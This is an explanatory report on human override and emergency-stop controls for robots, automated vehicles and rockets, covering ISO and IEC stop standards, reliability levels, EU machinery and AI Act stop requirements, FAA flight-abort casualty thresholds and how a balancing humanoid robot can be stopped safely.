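# Human override controls in robots and self-driving vehicles: design, placement and risk thresholds

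## What an override is and who might need one

Robots and automated vehicles move without a person directing each movement. A factory arm repeats a stored program for hours, while a driverless taxi chooses its own route and speed in city traffic. Many of these machines are heavy or fast enough to injure people, and they eventually encounter situations their designers did not plan for. Most therefore have some way for people to step in.

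An override is an action by which a person stops, takes over or changes what an automated machine is doing. Pressing the stop button on a robot cell is an override, and so is braking in a car that is steering itself. It is not an override when a machine halts because its own sensors have detected an obstacle, even if the machine ends up in the same position.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

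An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine's dangerous motion with a single action. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires the emergency stop to work at all times and take priority over every other function in every operating mode. The stop category determines whether the power goes off at once or only after controlled braking. The stop holds until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not set the machine moving again.

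A protective stop is one that the machine's own sensors or safety logic start without human action. In a wiring example from a robot maker's *Safety manual for robot*, a presence sensor sends its signal to a safety input on the robot's controller, which halts the robot.

The 2025 edition of ISO's standards for industrial robots requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee. The emergency stop must end every hazardous function of the machine, and the protective stop must end those that the protective devices are meant to control. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* also requires both stops in every robot system, and requires the emergency stop to be independent, presumably so that a failed sensor circuit does not also disable the button.

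The two stops cover different dangers. A protective stop responds only to what the machine is designed to detect. An emergency stop covers anything a person can recognise as wrong, but only if someone is watching and can reach the control in time. ISO therefore treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and sensors, and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for them. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident in which a worker entered the space around a robot that was running automatically, and the robot pinned the worker against a post. A button outside the fence would have been little use to the trapped worker. OSHA lists guarding that let a person in without causing a protective stop among the possible causes.

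### What people want from an override

A person who steps in may be after one of four things:

- To stop the machine: a worker hits the emergency stop because a robot arm is swinging towards a colleague.
- To take over: a driver grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a parked lorry.
- To redirect it: a passenger tells a driverless taxi to pull over, or to go to a hospital instead of the office.
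- To get out: a passenger in a taxi that has stopped needs the door to unlock.

One control rarely serves all four, and the four sometimes conflict. If a robot arm loses power while pressing someone against a wall, the arm stops but the person stays trapped. ISO requires that an emergency stop not impair functions such as releasing trapped people. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the standard for industrial robots, has a separate clause on moving a robot without drive power.

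Taking over requires the most skill. OSHA mentions that people who steer robots by hand commonly confuse directions. A worker may command a move to the left and see an overhead robot go right, because the robot's left is not the worker's. Stopping a robot doesn't require this knowledge, which is a good reason to let more people stop it than can be trusted to steer it.

### Who is near enough to act

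Six kinds of people may be in a position to intervene. What each of them can see, knows and may do varies with the machine and the local law, but the usual pattern looks like this:

| Person | Can see | Knows | May usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a robot | The machine and most of its work area | The task and the normal motion | Stop, reset, restart, change mode |
| Driver | The road and the dashboard | How to drive; less about what the automation will do next | Brake, steer, switch the automation off |
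| Passenger in a driverless vehicle | The cabin and the street outside | Where they want to go, and whether they feel ill or unsafe | Ask for a stop, change the destination, get out |
| Bystander | The outside of the machine, and often the danger itself | Little or nothing about the machine | Whatever the machine offers to strangers, which may be nothing |
| Emergency worker | The whole scene, including fire, casualties and closed roads | The emergency; the machine only after training | Direct traffic, and move or disable a vehicle where law and training permit |
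| Remote staff | Camera pictures and vehicle data, with some delay | The fleet and its software | Advise or instruct the machine, usually without steering it |

Which of these people a road vehicle has depends on its level of driving automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, rates from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but a driver supervises it the whole time and is expected to be ready to intervene at any moment. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does the whole driving task while it is switched on. At Level 3, someone in the vehicle, called the fallback user, must stay ready to resume driving when the vehicle issues a takeover request.

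A Level 4 vehicle can bring itself to a safe state without human help, within the area and conditions it is built for. A safe state is the condition that carries the least risk at that moment, and the vehicle reaches it by a minimal risk manoeuvre such as stopping on the shoulder. Everyone aboard may therefore be a passenger, possibly with no licence and no steering wheel, or the vehicle may be empty. Level 5 removes the limits on area and conditions but does not change who is aboard. Since there may be no driver from Level 4 up, any override has to suit passengers, people in the street or staff elsewhere.

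The person who best sees a danger often lacks the power to act on it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, separates the question of who may stop a machine from the question of whose knowledge counts. For an escalator the answers are the same, since anyone present may press the stop button and common sense is enough to know when. On a railway the answers differ. A passenger can raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers have to check it, because halting one train affects the trains behind it.

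The person who needs an override may not even have an account on the system. In one of Perez's scenarios, software lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account, and the oven has no mechanical switch that anybody could use. A passer-by would have much the same problem with a delivery robot that responds only to its owner's app.

Gaps of this kind may be common. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI systems, and no stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where a stop was feasible but absent, physical harms mostly involved a lack of technical means to stop the system, while informational, economic and societal harms mostly involved a lack of authority to stop it. The incidents come from a database of reported harms, so the 80% figure does not measure how often robots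 in general go unstopped.

People who have a stop button and the right to press it may still not use it. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat as the steps caught him. Perez recounts from the surveillance video that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

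### Interrupting a machine without shutting it down

Many reasons for stepping in are not emergencies, and a full shutdown is a clumsy response to them. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a preprint of a book chapter, Herrmann (2026) argues for a lighter override called an intervention, which changes what an automated system does for a limited time or in a single case. The system stays active in the background and then resumes.

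Herrmann's running example is a self-parking car. The driver might pause the manoeuvre until a group of approaching preschool children has passed, or take the wheel and park by hand because the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. The driver could also let the car continue parking itself but tell it to change direction further from the tree this time. Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by how much planning they demand of the person, from a simple pause at the lowest level to managing several interdependent processes at once at the highest.

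The benefit is clearest with the automatic emergency brake on lorries. Cars joining a motorway sometimes cut in close ahead of a lorry and trigger braking that its driver does not want. Some drivers switch the system off there and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann's intervention button would suspend the system for a preset time, after which it would come back on and signal that it was active again.

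Herrmann's case rests partly on the claim that, because an emergency stop can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart, people tend to avoid it and let the machine run on, which may lead them into workarounds. Herrmann offers no counts or observations of people declining to press a button, and states that the six levels come from analysis, not empirical work. Herrmann also says the wider proposal would be hard to test, because nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface and the situations that call for one are too exceptional to reproduce easily in a laboratory.

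The claim is still plausible. OSHA lists pressure to resume operations quickly, from employers and sometimes from workers themselves, as a source of robot hazards. In aviation, pilots on an unstable approach are supposed to abandon the landing and go around, which takes extra time and fuel. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites, though it is unclear from this figure whether the other crews continued because of the extra time and fuel.

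Making machines easier to restart cannot be the whole remedy, because the riders on the escalator near Boston had almost nothing to lose by stopping it and still did not. Some people also seem to press the emergency stop on industrial robots when nothing is wrong. The 2025 robot standards call for a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, and IBF Solutions explains that one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. This misuse also favours a second, milder control, though for a different reason from Herrmann's.

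If Herrmann is right, the burden of restarting also makes it harder to meet one of ISO's central requirements, that a person can decide to use the emergency stop without considering the effects. Designers can ensure that pressing it creates no new danger, but an operator who expects to spend the next hour restarting a production line still has that effect to consider.

Automatic resumption can also be dangerous, which Herrmann's examples of parking and lorry brakes do not show. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its path, and the robot struck the worker. A machine that restarts by itself after a pause can hit anyone who has stepped close to see what was wrong. Pausing and resuming suits a delay or a change of plan, but a manual reset is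 worth the inconvenience where somebody may be within reach of the machine.

### Three thresholds, on one delivery robot

Designing an override involves three thresholds that are easy to confuse. A wheeled delivery robot that carries groceries along the pavement at walking pace can illustrate them.

The requirement threshold is the level of risk above which a machine must have an override. A regulator or designer sets it before the robot is deployed. A robot so light that it could at worst bruise an ankle might fall below the threshold. There is a much stronger case for letting a stranger halt a robot that carries a heavy load across busy roads. ISO's general rule for emergency stops has no risk threshold and applies to every machine except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The industrial robot standard does not cover the grocery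 robot because it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public.

The trigger threshold is the estimated risk, during operation, at which the machine stops itself or calls a person. As a robot moves along the pavement, its software keeps estimating the chance of hitting someone. A low threshold makes the robot stop for every passing dog and block the way for wheelchair users, while a high one lets it keep moving when a toddler steps out of a doorway. The machine can stop and call at different points, and Perez notes that it is sometimes safest for the machine to stop before calling a person.

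The input threshold is how hard, how long or in what way a person must act before the machine treats the action as an override. Suppose a robot's wheel is on someone's foot, and that person shoves the robot or slaps a button on its lid. If the lightest touch counts, any shopping bag that brushes against the robot will also stop it. If the robot requires a two-second press, the person may not manage it. ISO's definition limits the designer's choices, because an emergency stop has to respond to a single human action. A stop that required a code or a second press to confirm would not qualify.

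## Deciding which machines need an override and how reliable it must be

Setting a requirement threshold means deciding, before a machine goes into use, whether it needs a control that lets a person stop it and how reliable that control must be. In machinery safety, both decisions start from a list of hazards, which are the specific ways the machine could hurt somebody. "The gripper crushes the hand of someone clearing a jam" is more useful than "the arm is dangerous" because a designer can ask how bad the injury would be, how often a hand is in that spot, and whether the person could pull it out in time.

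Designers should first try to remove each hazard or put a guard around it. The emergency stop is for the hazards that remain, so the risk assessment has to establish whether stopping the machine would reduce the risk from them.

### Whether a stop would help

The exemption that ISO makes for machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk can apply for at least three reasons.

A person may be too slow to prevent an injury by pressing a stop button. If a robot arm swings at 2 metres per second and an onlooker needs 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and hit the button, the arm travels 3 metres in that time. Pressing the button can't prevent a blow that lands within those 3 metres, though it might shorten the crushing that follows.

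A machine may cause harm even when it is not moving. A robot vacuum with a burning battery keeps burning after someone switches it off, and a vacuum parked on a dark landing can trip people whether or not it is running.

Stopping may also be worse than carrying on, most clearly for rockets. In *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, Wilde (2019) points out that ending a flight over a large landmass cannot keep all the debris away from populated areas and sometimes increases the risk. Stopping a delivery robot halfway across a road creates a milder version of the same problem.

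A stop can reduce some hazards on a machine but not others. On a plain reading of ISO's wording, the standard applies if a stop would reduce even one hazard, so few powerful machines are exempt.

### From a risk rating to a permitted failure rate

Stops fail too. A contact welds shut, a wire breaks, or the software that should react to the button has crashed. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, links the seriousness of a hazard to the reliability of whatever protects people from it. Its risk graph is a decision tree with three forks, and the assessor rates the hazard as if the protection did not exist:

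- **Severity:** slight injury that normally heals, or serious injury that normally does not, including death.
- **Exposure:** people are in the danger area seldom and briefly, or often or for long periods. It makes no difference whether it is the same person each time.
- **Avoidance:** a person could get out of the way under some conditions, or hardly ever could.

Each branch of the tree ends in a required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level starts at a and rises by two for serious injury, one for frequent exposure and one if avoidance is hardly possible. An assessor who can show that the hazardous event is improbable may lower the result by one level.

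Each level has a limit on dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the protection unable to work when someone needs it. Such a failure leads to injury only if someone needs the protection while the fault is present.

| Required level | Ratings that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | At that limit, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Slight, seldom, avoidable | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours (1 year of continuous running) |
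| b | Slight, and either frequent or hardly avoidable | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| c | Slight, frequent and hardly avoidable; or serious, seldom and avoidable | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours (38 years) |
| d | Serious, and either frequent or hardly avoidable | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| e | Serious, frequent and hardly avoidable | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

ISO's emergency-stop standard adds a floor: an emergency stop must reach at least level c, even where the graph gives a or b.

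The level applies to the whole chain from the button to the motor. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Siemens study, gives figures for a conventional emergency stop built to level e. The button and its monitoring contribute about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the safety controller contributes 5 (2 from the processor, 1 from the input module and 2 from the output module). Together, these parts account for about 6% of the failure rate that level e allows. The rest of the chain is a pair of contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power.

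To claim the level, the designer has to show enough redundancy, enough self-testing and enough resistance to a single cause, such as a power surge, disabling both channels at once, as well as a low failure rate. In the Siemens example, the self-tests detect at least 99% of dangerous failures.

The method can't yet show that a walking robot's stop is reliable enough. Ding and colleagues put a conventional safety chain around a Unitree G1, a humanoid that moved small cubes between two workstations. They could account for everything up to the point where the stop command left the safety controller. After that, the robot has to stay on its feet, which depends on balancing software running on a computer without a safety rating. Nobody has a failure rate for that part, so it has no performance level. A designer could calculate that a humanoid's stop needs level d but would have no accepted way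 to show that it meets that level.

### Three machines on the risk graph

The ratings below are one reasonable reading for three ordinary machines, and another assessor might differ on several of them.

| Machine and hazard | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level | Would a stop by a person help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum: brush catches a finger or hair | Slight | Seldom | Possible | a | A little, though lifting the vacuum may work as well |
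| Delivery robot: wheel comes to rest on a foot | Slight | Frequent | Hardly possible | c | Yes |
| Delivery robot: knocks over a frail pedestrian | Serious | Frequent | Possible | d | Rarely, because it comes too late |
| Industrial arm in a fenced cell: strikes a worker inside | Serious | Seldom | Hardly possible | d | Sometimes, if a colleague is watching |
| The same arm without a fence | Serious | Frequent | Hardly possible | e | Sometimes |

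The pause button on a robot vacuum is a convenience, and it would be hard to justify building it to performance level c, which an emergency stop needs. Household appliances have their own safety standards, and level a requires little more than ordinary electronics.

The delivery robot gets two levels because the level is set separately for each protection against a hazard. A button on the lid is sensible protection for a trapped foot and needs level c. No passer-by will press it in time to prevent a collision, so protection against knocking people over has to be a protective stop triggered by the robot's own sensors, at level d. A manufacturer should not spend on an excellent button at the expense of the sensors.

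This example also shows how coarse the graph is. A healthy adult can step aside for a robot moving at walking pace, but a toddler or a blind person may not be able to, and an assessor considering them will choose "hardly possible". That one judgement raises the required level from d to e and lowers the permitted failure rate tenfold.

The fence around the industrial arm keeps people away, and because fewer people are then exposed, the required level drops from e to d. Removing the fence so people can work beside the arm requires either more reliable electronics or a slower and weaker arm that changes the other two ratings.

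The graph leaves out the number of machines and the number of victims, which doesn't matter much in a factory but does on public roads. A single arm running round the clock accumulates 8,760 hours a year, and at the highest failure rate level d allows, its protection would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. Ten thousand delivery robots working ten hours a day accumulate 36.5 million hours a year, so the same rate would produce about 36 dangerous failures annually across the fleet. The graph also puts one broken hip in the same "serious" category as a lorry driving into a crowd.

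### What the law requires

Most of the binding requirements for robots in Europe come from machinery law. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive whose emergency-stop clause is very similar. Machinery must have at least one emergency stop device that is easy to recognise and see, and quick to reach. The exemptions are much the same as ISO's, but the Regulation specifies that a stop would not lessen the risk if it would not shorten the stopping time or would not make the necessary special measures possible.

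The Regulation also has a supervision clause for autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, such a machine must let a remote supervisor see what it is doing, learn of dangerous situations that call for intervention, and stop it. If the supervision function is off, the machine must not be able to operate. A delivery robot therefore may not run without a supervisor, whatever its weight or speed.

Of the three machines in the table, the industrial arm falls under the Regulation and the delivery robot most likely does. The robot vacuum does not, because the Regulation excludes household appliances, which are covered by the rules on electrical and radio equipment. Cars and lorries have separate approval rules.

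For industrial robots, the detailed requirements are in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, a voluntary standard that manufacturers use to show that they meet the law. The previous edition, from 2011, set level d with redundant channels as the general default for safety functions. The 2025 edition sets requirements for each function and distinguishes small, slow, weak arms from other robots. According to Ding and colleagues, the standard is still based on the assumption that a robot is safe once it has stopped or lost power, so it does not settle how a humanoid should stop.

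Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in it or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the business using the system must assign someone to oversee it. The requirement depends on whether the Act classes the system as high-risk, which is a much cruder test than the risk graph. A robot arm that only repeats a program written by a person is not an AI system under the Act.

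An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has also delayed those duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. Europe's machinery rules will therefore require a stop on a new robot well before the AI Act does.

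Perez considers the stop clause weak even as written. The Act does not define a safe state or specify who is responsible if a stop comes too late. Only the business running the system controls the stop button. Regulators can have a dangerous system withdrawn or disabled, but through separate procedures that do not mention the stop.

The picture elsewhere is thinner. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company frameworks, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven:

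- the EU AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- China's 2023 measures on generative AI and 2026 measures on human-like AI
- South Korea's two framework acts, on AI and on intelligent informatization
- Vietnam's AI law

Only the EU Act, the Korean informatization act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other laws apply to a service or to permission to use it. California's law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, although Perez doubts that a power held by so many officials would work in an emergency.

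Seven out of forty is the wrong count for robots because Perez included only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. This left out vehicle codes and other laws on activities that have since come to involve AI. The sample also omits the Machinery Regulation, which requires a stop on robot arms. The survey is better evidence about chatbots and software agents, which machinery law does not cover.

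### The number for rockets

None of these laws sets a level of risk above which a machine must have a stop, but the US rules for commercial rocket launches do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses these launches as well as regulating aircraft. Its launch rules, Part 450 of the federal aviation and space regulations, have governed all US launch licences since March 2026, after a five-year transition (FAA, 2026).

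A flight-abort system ends a rocket's flight, usually by shutting down the engines or blowing the rocket apart before it can reach people. Under the old rules, nearly every expendable rocket bound for orbit needed a highly reliable flight-abort system. Under Part 450, the requirement depends on how much harm a failure could cause.

The measure is conditional expected casualties, meaning the average number of people who would be seriously injured or killed if a given failure happened. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), the agency's guidance on the rule, defines it as the expected casualties from an event divided by the probability of the event:

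E[C | event] = E_C(event) / P(event)

The operator calculates this for each reasonably foreseeable type of failure, normally for every second of flight, and counts only people in areas outside the control of anyone involved in the launch. The calculation leaves out any benefit from an abort system, because the highest result determines whether the rocket needs one. The thresholds below come from the text of the rule in *Safety Requirements* on eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

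| Conditional expected casualties in the worst case | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | No abort system for this purpose |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | An abort system in which no credible fault can add to the public's risk, tested beyond the conditions expected in flight |
| Above 0.01 | A highly reliable abort system: design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence |

The 0.999 reliability figure applies to the equipment on the rocket and separately to any equipment on the ground. If both have to work, the combined reliability can be as low as 0.998. The current rule has no reliability figure for the middle band, although the FAA's 2019 proposal had one of 0.975, which Wilde reports.

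Suppose a rocket climbs past a coastal town, and a guidance failure in the fortieth second would injure 0.02 people on average, or one person for every fifty such failures. If the chance of that failure is one in 10,000, it adds 0.02 × 0.0001 to the ordinary risk of the launch, or two expected casualties per million launches. That is far below the rule's limit of one per 10,000 launches, so the rocket would pass on ordinary risk alone. But the conditional figure, which assumes the failure happens, is 0.02. That is twice the upper threshold, so the rocket needs the highly reliable system however improbable the failure is.

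The FAA chose this measure because failure probabilities for new rockets are poorly known. Wilde, who works at the agency, says they are typically the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of public risk. New rockets from experienced manufacturers have failed on about 30% of first launches, and those from newcomers about twice as often. The most reliable rockets fail on about 1% of launches. For comparison, US airliners had about three accidents per ten million departures between 1984 and 2013.

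Light aircraft are the benchmark for the thresholds. The FAA counted 12,644 fatal accidents in the United States from 1982 to 2019, of which 117 killed someone on the ground, or around 0.01 ground deaths per fatal accident. The lower threshold for rockets is a tenth of this, so when a rocket without an abort system fails, it should do much less damage on the ground than the average fatal crash of a type of aircraft that already flies over cities.

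A rocket above 0.001 can also go without the abort system if its record is good enough. The worse its failures would be, the better the record has to be. The guidance bases its standards on light aircraft and airliners. They are about eight fatal failures per million flights where an accident kills 0.01 people on the ground on average, and about eight per ten million where the average is one. Showing from flight records alone that a rocket meets the less strict standard would take 87,000 flights without a failure, and would give only 50% confidence. The FAA expects that, for now, only the parts of a flight in which an aircraft carries the rocket could qualify.

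The threshold determines whether something must be able to stop the rocket, but the rule allows either a person or a computer to do it. Range officers used to make every decision to destroy a rocket. When a computer decides, the abort is a protective stop rather than an override.

In November 2026 the FAA proposed amendments to the rule, including one that would let operators disable and reactivate the abort system during certain phases of a mission, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a law-firm briefing, gives 9 December as the deadline for comments. Both sources describe changes to when an operator must abort a flight, but neither mentions a change to the casualty figures used to decide whether a rocket needs an abort system.

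### Whether such a number could work for robots and cars

The strongest reason to copy the rocket rule is that a manufacturer cannot avoid fitting a stop by claiming that its software almost never fails, because the calculation assumes the software has failed. This matters most for new machines, whose makers have the least evidence for such claims. Manufacturers should also do the calculation early in the design. The FAA notes that adding an abort system while preparing for a specific launch is generally not feasible, and adding a stop circuit to thousands of robots already on the pavement would not be much easier.

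A threshold of this kind could separate delivery robots that need different treatment. Suppose that when a light robot's sensors fail to register a pedestrian ahead, the robot makes contact one time in ten, and one contact in 200 causes a serious injury. The probability of serious injury given the sensor failure is then 0.0005, which is below the lower threshold. For a heavier robot on a crowded street, with contact one time in two and a serious injury in one contact out of 50, the probability is 0.01, twenty times higher and right at the upper threshold. These inputs are made up, but factors like a robot's weight and the number of people around it should decide which treatment it needs.

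The first half of the rule does not work well for cars. When a car at 50 km/h fails to brake for someone crossing, a serious injury is likely, so the conditional figure is near one. Every car would exceed the upper threshold many times over, and the calculation would only confirm that cars need brakes and a way to stop. The second half, which ties the reliability of the stop to the harm it prevents, could still be useful, particularly for large vehicles that can hurt many people at once, a distinction the risk graph does not make.

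The figure also depends on which event the rule treats as certain. It is much lower for a car if the sensors fail at a random moment than if they fail as a child steps out, and a manufacturer would naturally prefer to assume the former. The FAA removes most of this leeway by fixing the interval at one second and taking the worst result. Even so, Wilde says that specifying which event to treat as certain was a challenge for rockets. A rule for vehicles would have to specify the event for each street, or at least for each type of street.

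Casualty estimates for new machines are weak. Falling debris follows well-understood physics and the people below mostly don't react to it, whereas people near a robot dodge it, shove it or freeze, and their injuries depend on their age and which part of the body it hits. There is barely any data on humanoids falling on people. Listing the possible failures is also difficult. The FAA wants the list to come from a methodical assessment of the whole system and says that brainstorming is not enough, but driving software that has learned from examples doesn't break down into parts with known ways of failing.

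The estimate doesn't need to be very good. The two thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two or three will often still land in the right band. Mass, speed and force also limit what a machine can do to a person, even when nobody knows how often it will go wrong. Estimates made after the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003 give some idea of the precision available. Wilde reports that analysts put the expected casualties on the ground from such a breakup at 0.14 to 0.36, depending on how much of the shuttle reached the ground. The highest figure is 2.6 times the lowest, and both are far above 0.01. Rocket failure rates, by contrast, vary by a factor of 60, from about 1% for the most reliable models to about 60% for newcomers' first launches.

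The same analysis shows a weakness in the reply, because the number of people beneath the shuttle's debris affected the risk more than anything about the vehicle. Nobody on the ground was hurt, though the chance of at least one casualty was about one in five. If the shuttle had come down one orbit later, scattering debris over Houston, the chance would have been between 89% and 98%. A figure calculated for a delivery robot in a quiet suburb is a poor guide to the risk from the same robot outside a railway station, so an approval would have to name the places it covers.

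On balance, the reply holds for harm caused by weight and speed, but not for failures that nobody has thought to list. This suggests that a robot above a casualty threshold should have a stop, while a robot below it should still have to pass the ordinary hazard assessment before its maker can leave the stop out.

The difficulty of proving reliability is another reason to require stops on new machines. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a stop works 999 times in 1,000 takes about 3,000 consecutive successes. A robot manufacturer could do that in a few weeks with a test rig that presses the button, although tests in a clean workshop would not cover rain, dirt or flat batteries. Proving that the machine is safe enough to need no stop takes far more testing, as the 87,000 flights show.

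Large driverless fleets could eventually collect that much experience, since a thousand taxis make more trips in a week than there have ever been rocket launches. But the FAA accepts a flight record only for the same vehicle, with only small modifications allowed. Under a similar rule, a taxi company that replaces its driving software every few weeks would have to show each time that the new version is close enough to the old one for the earlier record to count.

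## Choosing what the machine does when someone intervenes

A designer who gives a machine a stop control also has to decide what the machine does when someone uses it. A bench saw can just stop, because a blade at rest rarely hurts anyone. But a walking robot falls over if its motors lose power, and a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. The designer has to choose a safe state for each hazard, work out how the machine reaches it, and decide who may restart the machine.

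### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to when the actuators lose power. Actuators are the motors, cylinders and valves that move the machine. The control electronics may stay on in all three.

| Category | What happens first | What happens next | Actuators at standstill | May an emergency stop use it? |
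|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the actuators goes off at once | The machine coasts to rest, or mechanical brakes stop it | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine under power | The power goes off once the machine is at rest | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine under power | The power stays on and the motors hold their position | On | No |

An emergency stop can be either category 0 or category 1, according to the safety consultants Bumpus and O'Donovan and to *E-Stop*, a guide from the safety-sensor maker Leuze. The manufacturer chooses between them in the risk assessment. NFPA 79, the US standard for industrial machinery, uses the same three stop categories, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*.

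If a heavy drum takes 40 seconds to coast to rest but its motor can brake it in 3, a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, leaves the drum turning for 40 seconds with someone's sleeve caught in it. A category 1 stop uses the motor to brake the drum in 3 seconds and then cuts the power, so a later fault in the controls can't restart it. But this braking relies on the motor's electronics, which may be the part that has failed, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a set delay even if the drum is still turning.

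Category 0, which Schneider Electric describes as an uncontrolled stop, needs the fewest working parts. It suits machines that friction or spring-loaded brakes bring to rest quickly. Category 2 is useful for a pause, because a robot can hold a part in mid-air and resume from the same position. But the motors still have power, so a single fault could move the machine while someone is reaching into it.

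Cutting a machine's power does not always stop its movement. Leuze gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake, which can drop under its own weight after the compressed air that drives it has been safely shut off.

### Release and restart

An emergency stop button stays pressed in until someone deliberately releases it, usually with a twist. Since the release must not restart the machine, Bumpus and O'Donovan call for a separate start command. If a machine has several emergency stop buttons, nobody may start it until someone has released and acknowledged each one.

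On a production line the whole sequence might run like this:

1. A worker presses a button. The line stops and the button stays in.
2. Someone finds out what was wrong and deals with it.
3. Someone twists the button and acknowledges the stop on the control panel. Nothing moves yet.
4. An operator checks that everyone is clear and gives the start command.

The person who twists the button to release it is often not the person who pressed it. A worker might press the button at one end of a conveyor and reach in to clear a jam, while a colleague at the other end sees only a stopped line and thinks someone forgot to release the button. If the twist started the conveyor, it could pull the worker's hand in. With a separate start command, the colleague would have to release the button and then also start the conveyor by mistake. This is still weak protection for a long repair, so maintenance workers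 normally lock the power off and keep the key.

A manual restart matters just as much when the machine's own sensors triggered the stop, as in OSHA's case of the worker cleaning a reflector.

### When stopping at once makes things worse

An escalator is about the simplest machine with a public stop button, but Perez points out that pressing the button without cause can injure riders because the escalator stops immediately.

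On many European trains, when a passenger pulls the emergency handle, the driver gets an alarm and can delay the braking. In a tunnel, this lets the driver keep the train moving until it is out in the open. If the train stopped inside, smoke from a burning carriage would collect in the tunnel, rescuers would have few ways in, and passengers might have to walk out along a narrow path in the dark. At 160 km/h, a train with 5 km of tunnel ahead is outside in just under two minutes.

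That delay would be dangerous if a train were leaving a platform with someone's arm caught in the door. The handle should therefore work immediately near a platform, and the driver should be able to delay it only after the train is clear. It also helps if the driver, who knows where the train is, can ask the passenger what has gone wrong. A handle that the driver can delay would not qualify as an emergency stop on a factory machine, where the stop has priority over every other function.

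Process plants need what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown, in which the equipment stops in a particular order. For example, if a reactor combines two chemicals that give off heat as they react, the operators first close the feed valves but keep the stirrer and cooling water running, because the chemicals already inside go on reacting. They release pressure if it builds up, and stop the stirrer and pumps only when the contents have cooled. A single button that cut all power would stop the cooling while the reaction continued.

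A plant can also lose power by accident, so engineers commonly fit springs that close the feed valves and open the cooling valves when the power fails. The pumps need a backup power supply.

Someone caught in a moving part can't wait for a plant to shut down in sequence. A stirrer or conveyor may therefore need its own immediate stop as well as the button that starts the plant shutdown, and the designer then has to check how that stop affects the rest of the plant. According to Leuze, an emergency stop must cover the whole machine unless that would cause hazards, and it must not impair the safety functions of neighbouring machines. The emergency stop should leave out parts such as the reactor's cooling pump, which could create a hazard if it stopped.

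### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Most factory machines are safe without power. A two-legged humanoid robot, however, balances by constantly making small corrections with its motors. If the power goes off, it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

Ding and colleagues found no accepted way to rate the reliability of a humanoid's stop, so they defined the safe state of their Unitree G1 as standing still and balanced. The robot worked in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres, with a conveyor around most of it and a light curtain (a row of light beams) across the open side. Breaking the beams or pressing the emergency stop sent the robot a wireless command to halt, and an operator had to reset the system by hand before the robot could move again. The robot was also meant to stand still if it lost contact with the safety controller.

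The study tentatively likens this to a category 1 stop but leaves the classification open until someone checks whether and when the robot's power goes off. If the motors stay on while the robot stands, the stop fits the definition of category 2, which is not allowed for emergency stops. A humanoid could meet the rule by sitting or lying down before the power goes off, but that takes longer and makes it more likely to hit someone.

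Most of the delay in stopping the robot comes from its physical movement. Detecting a person, reading the signal and running the safety program take at most 61 milliseconds. The wireless message usually takes 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the robot's computer up to 20 more. The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1 second to come to rest. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can topple it.

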